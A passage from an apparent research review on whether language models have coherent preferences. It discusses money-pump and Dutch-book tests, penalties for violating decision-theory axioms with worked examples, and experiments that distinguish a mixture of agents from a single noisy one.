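The model could therefore have fairly coherent preferences within each mood but not overall. Suppose an angry prompt leads it to swap a sure $5 for a gamble worth $4 on average, and a frightened prompt then leads it to swap the gamble for a sure $3. A trader who could set the mood would make $2 for certain. Tak and colleagues studied separate choices, so this sequence only illustrates what their results would allow.

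Giving models a profession, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made their spending choices substantially less consistent in a 2025 study by S. Wen, cited in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026).

The order of the options can mislead researchers too. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 split on every pair. That looks like indifference, or like a mixture of two equally weighted components with opposite preferences. Reporting the two orders separately would show the bias toward the first option.

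### Arbitrage, and axioms as penalties

Forecasts allow a more direct test for sure losses. Andrews describes work by Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025), who asked models for the probabilities of logically related events, such as an event and its negation. They measured how much an adversary could improve the forecasts however the events turned out. They found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reasoned at length, and models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Andrews also cites A. Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who constructed Dutch books and money pumps against language models.

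Several theorems in decision theory state that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective explains them. Andrews proposes training models to reduce their violations of such axioms. A developer could ask a model many made-up questions, calculate how far its answers are from satisfying the axioms, and penalize it by that amount, without anyone having to judge which answers are right.

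For probabilities, the penalty is the largest sure profit a bettor could make per dollar staked:

L = max over stakes b of min over outcomes ω of Σ bᵢ·(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain in Boston, 0.3 to rain in both Boston and New York, and 0.4 to rain in Boston but not New York. The last two should add up to 0.6. A bettor can buy a $1 ticket on the first event for $0.60 and sell $1 tickets on the other two for $0.70 in total. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, so the bettor always makes $0.10. Dividing that by the three $1 stakes gives a penalty of 0.033. This is also how far the model would have to move each probability to make them consistent, raising the first to 0.633 and lowering the others to 0.267 and 0.367.

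Andrews tests preferences with shopping budgets. Suppose a model with $10 buys four apples and two oranges when apples cost $2 and oranges cost $1, although two apples and four oranges would have cost only $8. When the prices are reversed, it buys two apples and four oranges, although the first basket would now have cost $8. Each choice implies that the model prefers the basket it bought to the other one, so no utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both choices. The usual efficiency index for this pair is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if one counts only alternatives that cost less than 80 per cent of the budget. The penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

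A policy mixture can behave this way even if each component is consistent. If the first question draws a component that strongly prefers apples and the second draws one that strongly prefers oranges, the system can buy more of whichever fruit is expensive. The penalty would then push the system toward a single utility function, but only if each question came in a new conversation. If the system kept the same component throughout one conversation, its answers would be consistent and there would be nothing to penalize.

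Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, since its answers as a forecaster needn't agree with its answers as a shopper. He also recommends describing the same problem in several ways and counting any differences in the model's answers as violations. This second check is meant to catch mixtures whose weights depend on wording, which a trader can exploit by describing the same ticket differently.

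Andrews also proposes a joint test of beliefs and utilities, in which a model divides money between assets that pay out in different states of the world. A utility mixture whose components have different beliefs could fail this test because its utilities can depend on the state, as in the duel. A more permissive version allows state-dependent utilities, so comparing the two results could reveal this kind of mixture.

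Andrews proposes these penalties but doesn't train a model on them. He stresses that coherence isn't enough for good behavior, because a model that incurs no penalty could still have terrible goals. Reducing inconsistency seems feasible, since Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced drift, and Andrews cites work in which training on real forecasting results also reduced arbitrage.

### Telling a mixture from one noisy agent

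An agent with one utility function that sometimes makes mistakes can choose much like a mixture of agents that never do. The triangle inequality, which Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober applied to 20 models, doesn't distinguish the two, and a violation would count against both explanations. An agent with strict preferences that picks the wrong option 10 per cent of the time satisfies the inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 is less than 1. The random-utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted also satisfies it, since every draw of utilities ranks all the outcomes.

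Comparing choices within a conversation is more informative. Suppose a model makes the cautious choice 72 per cent of the time in each of two unrelated decisions, one about savings and one about travel insurance. It could be a mixture that draws a cautious or a bold component and keeps it, or a cautious agent that slips 28 per cent of the time. If it makes both decisions in one conversation, the two explanations predict:

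| | Both cautious | One of each | Both bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component drawn once and kept | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| One cautious agent that slips | 52% | 40% | 8% |

Preference cycles offer a similar test. If a model draws one transitive component and keeps it throughout a conversation, its choices there will never form a cycle. Random errors, however, should produce cycles about as often within a conversation as across separate ones. Mazeika and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues put each comparison to the model separately, so their results can't show whether cycles are rarer within a conversation. Kim and colleagues did collect repeated answers in one conversation, but they asked for a series of samples, which invites variety even from a model that has settled on an answer.

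A model can also see its earlier answers, and a single agent might repeat them to seem consistent. To rule this out, a researcher could edit the record so that the model appears to have made the bold choice about savings. A wish to seem consistent should affect later answers about savings, while a mixture that updates on the record should also become bolder about travel insurance. Regenerating the last reply in a game of twenty questions is a simpler test of whether the model has stored a choice of object, although a model that keeps private notes could pass by writing the object down.

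If a model splits its choices between two options, adding $5 to one of them would show whether the model is merely indifferent, but would not distinguish a mixture from a model that makes random errors. Ajayi and colleagues' seven versions resemble this test, but the steps between them change the substance of a statement and may also change which character the wording suggests. A cleaner test would start with pairs of options that the model chooses between fairly evenly, whichever is listed first, then add the same few dollars to one option and sample each answer in a new conversation.
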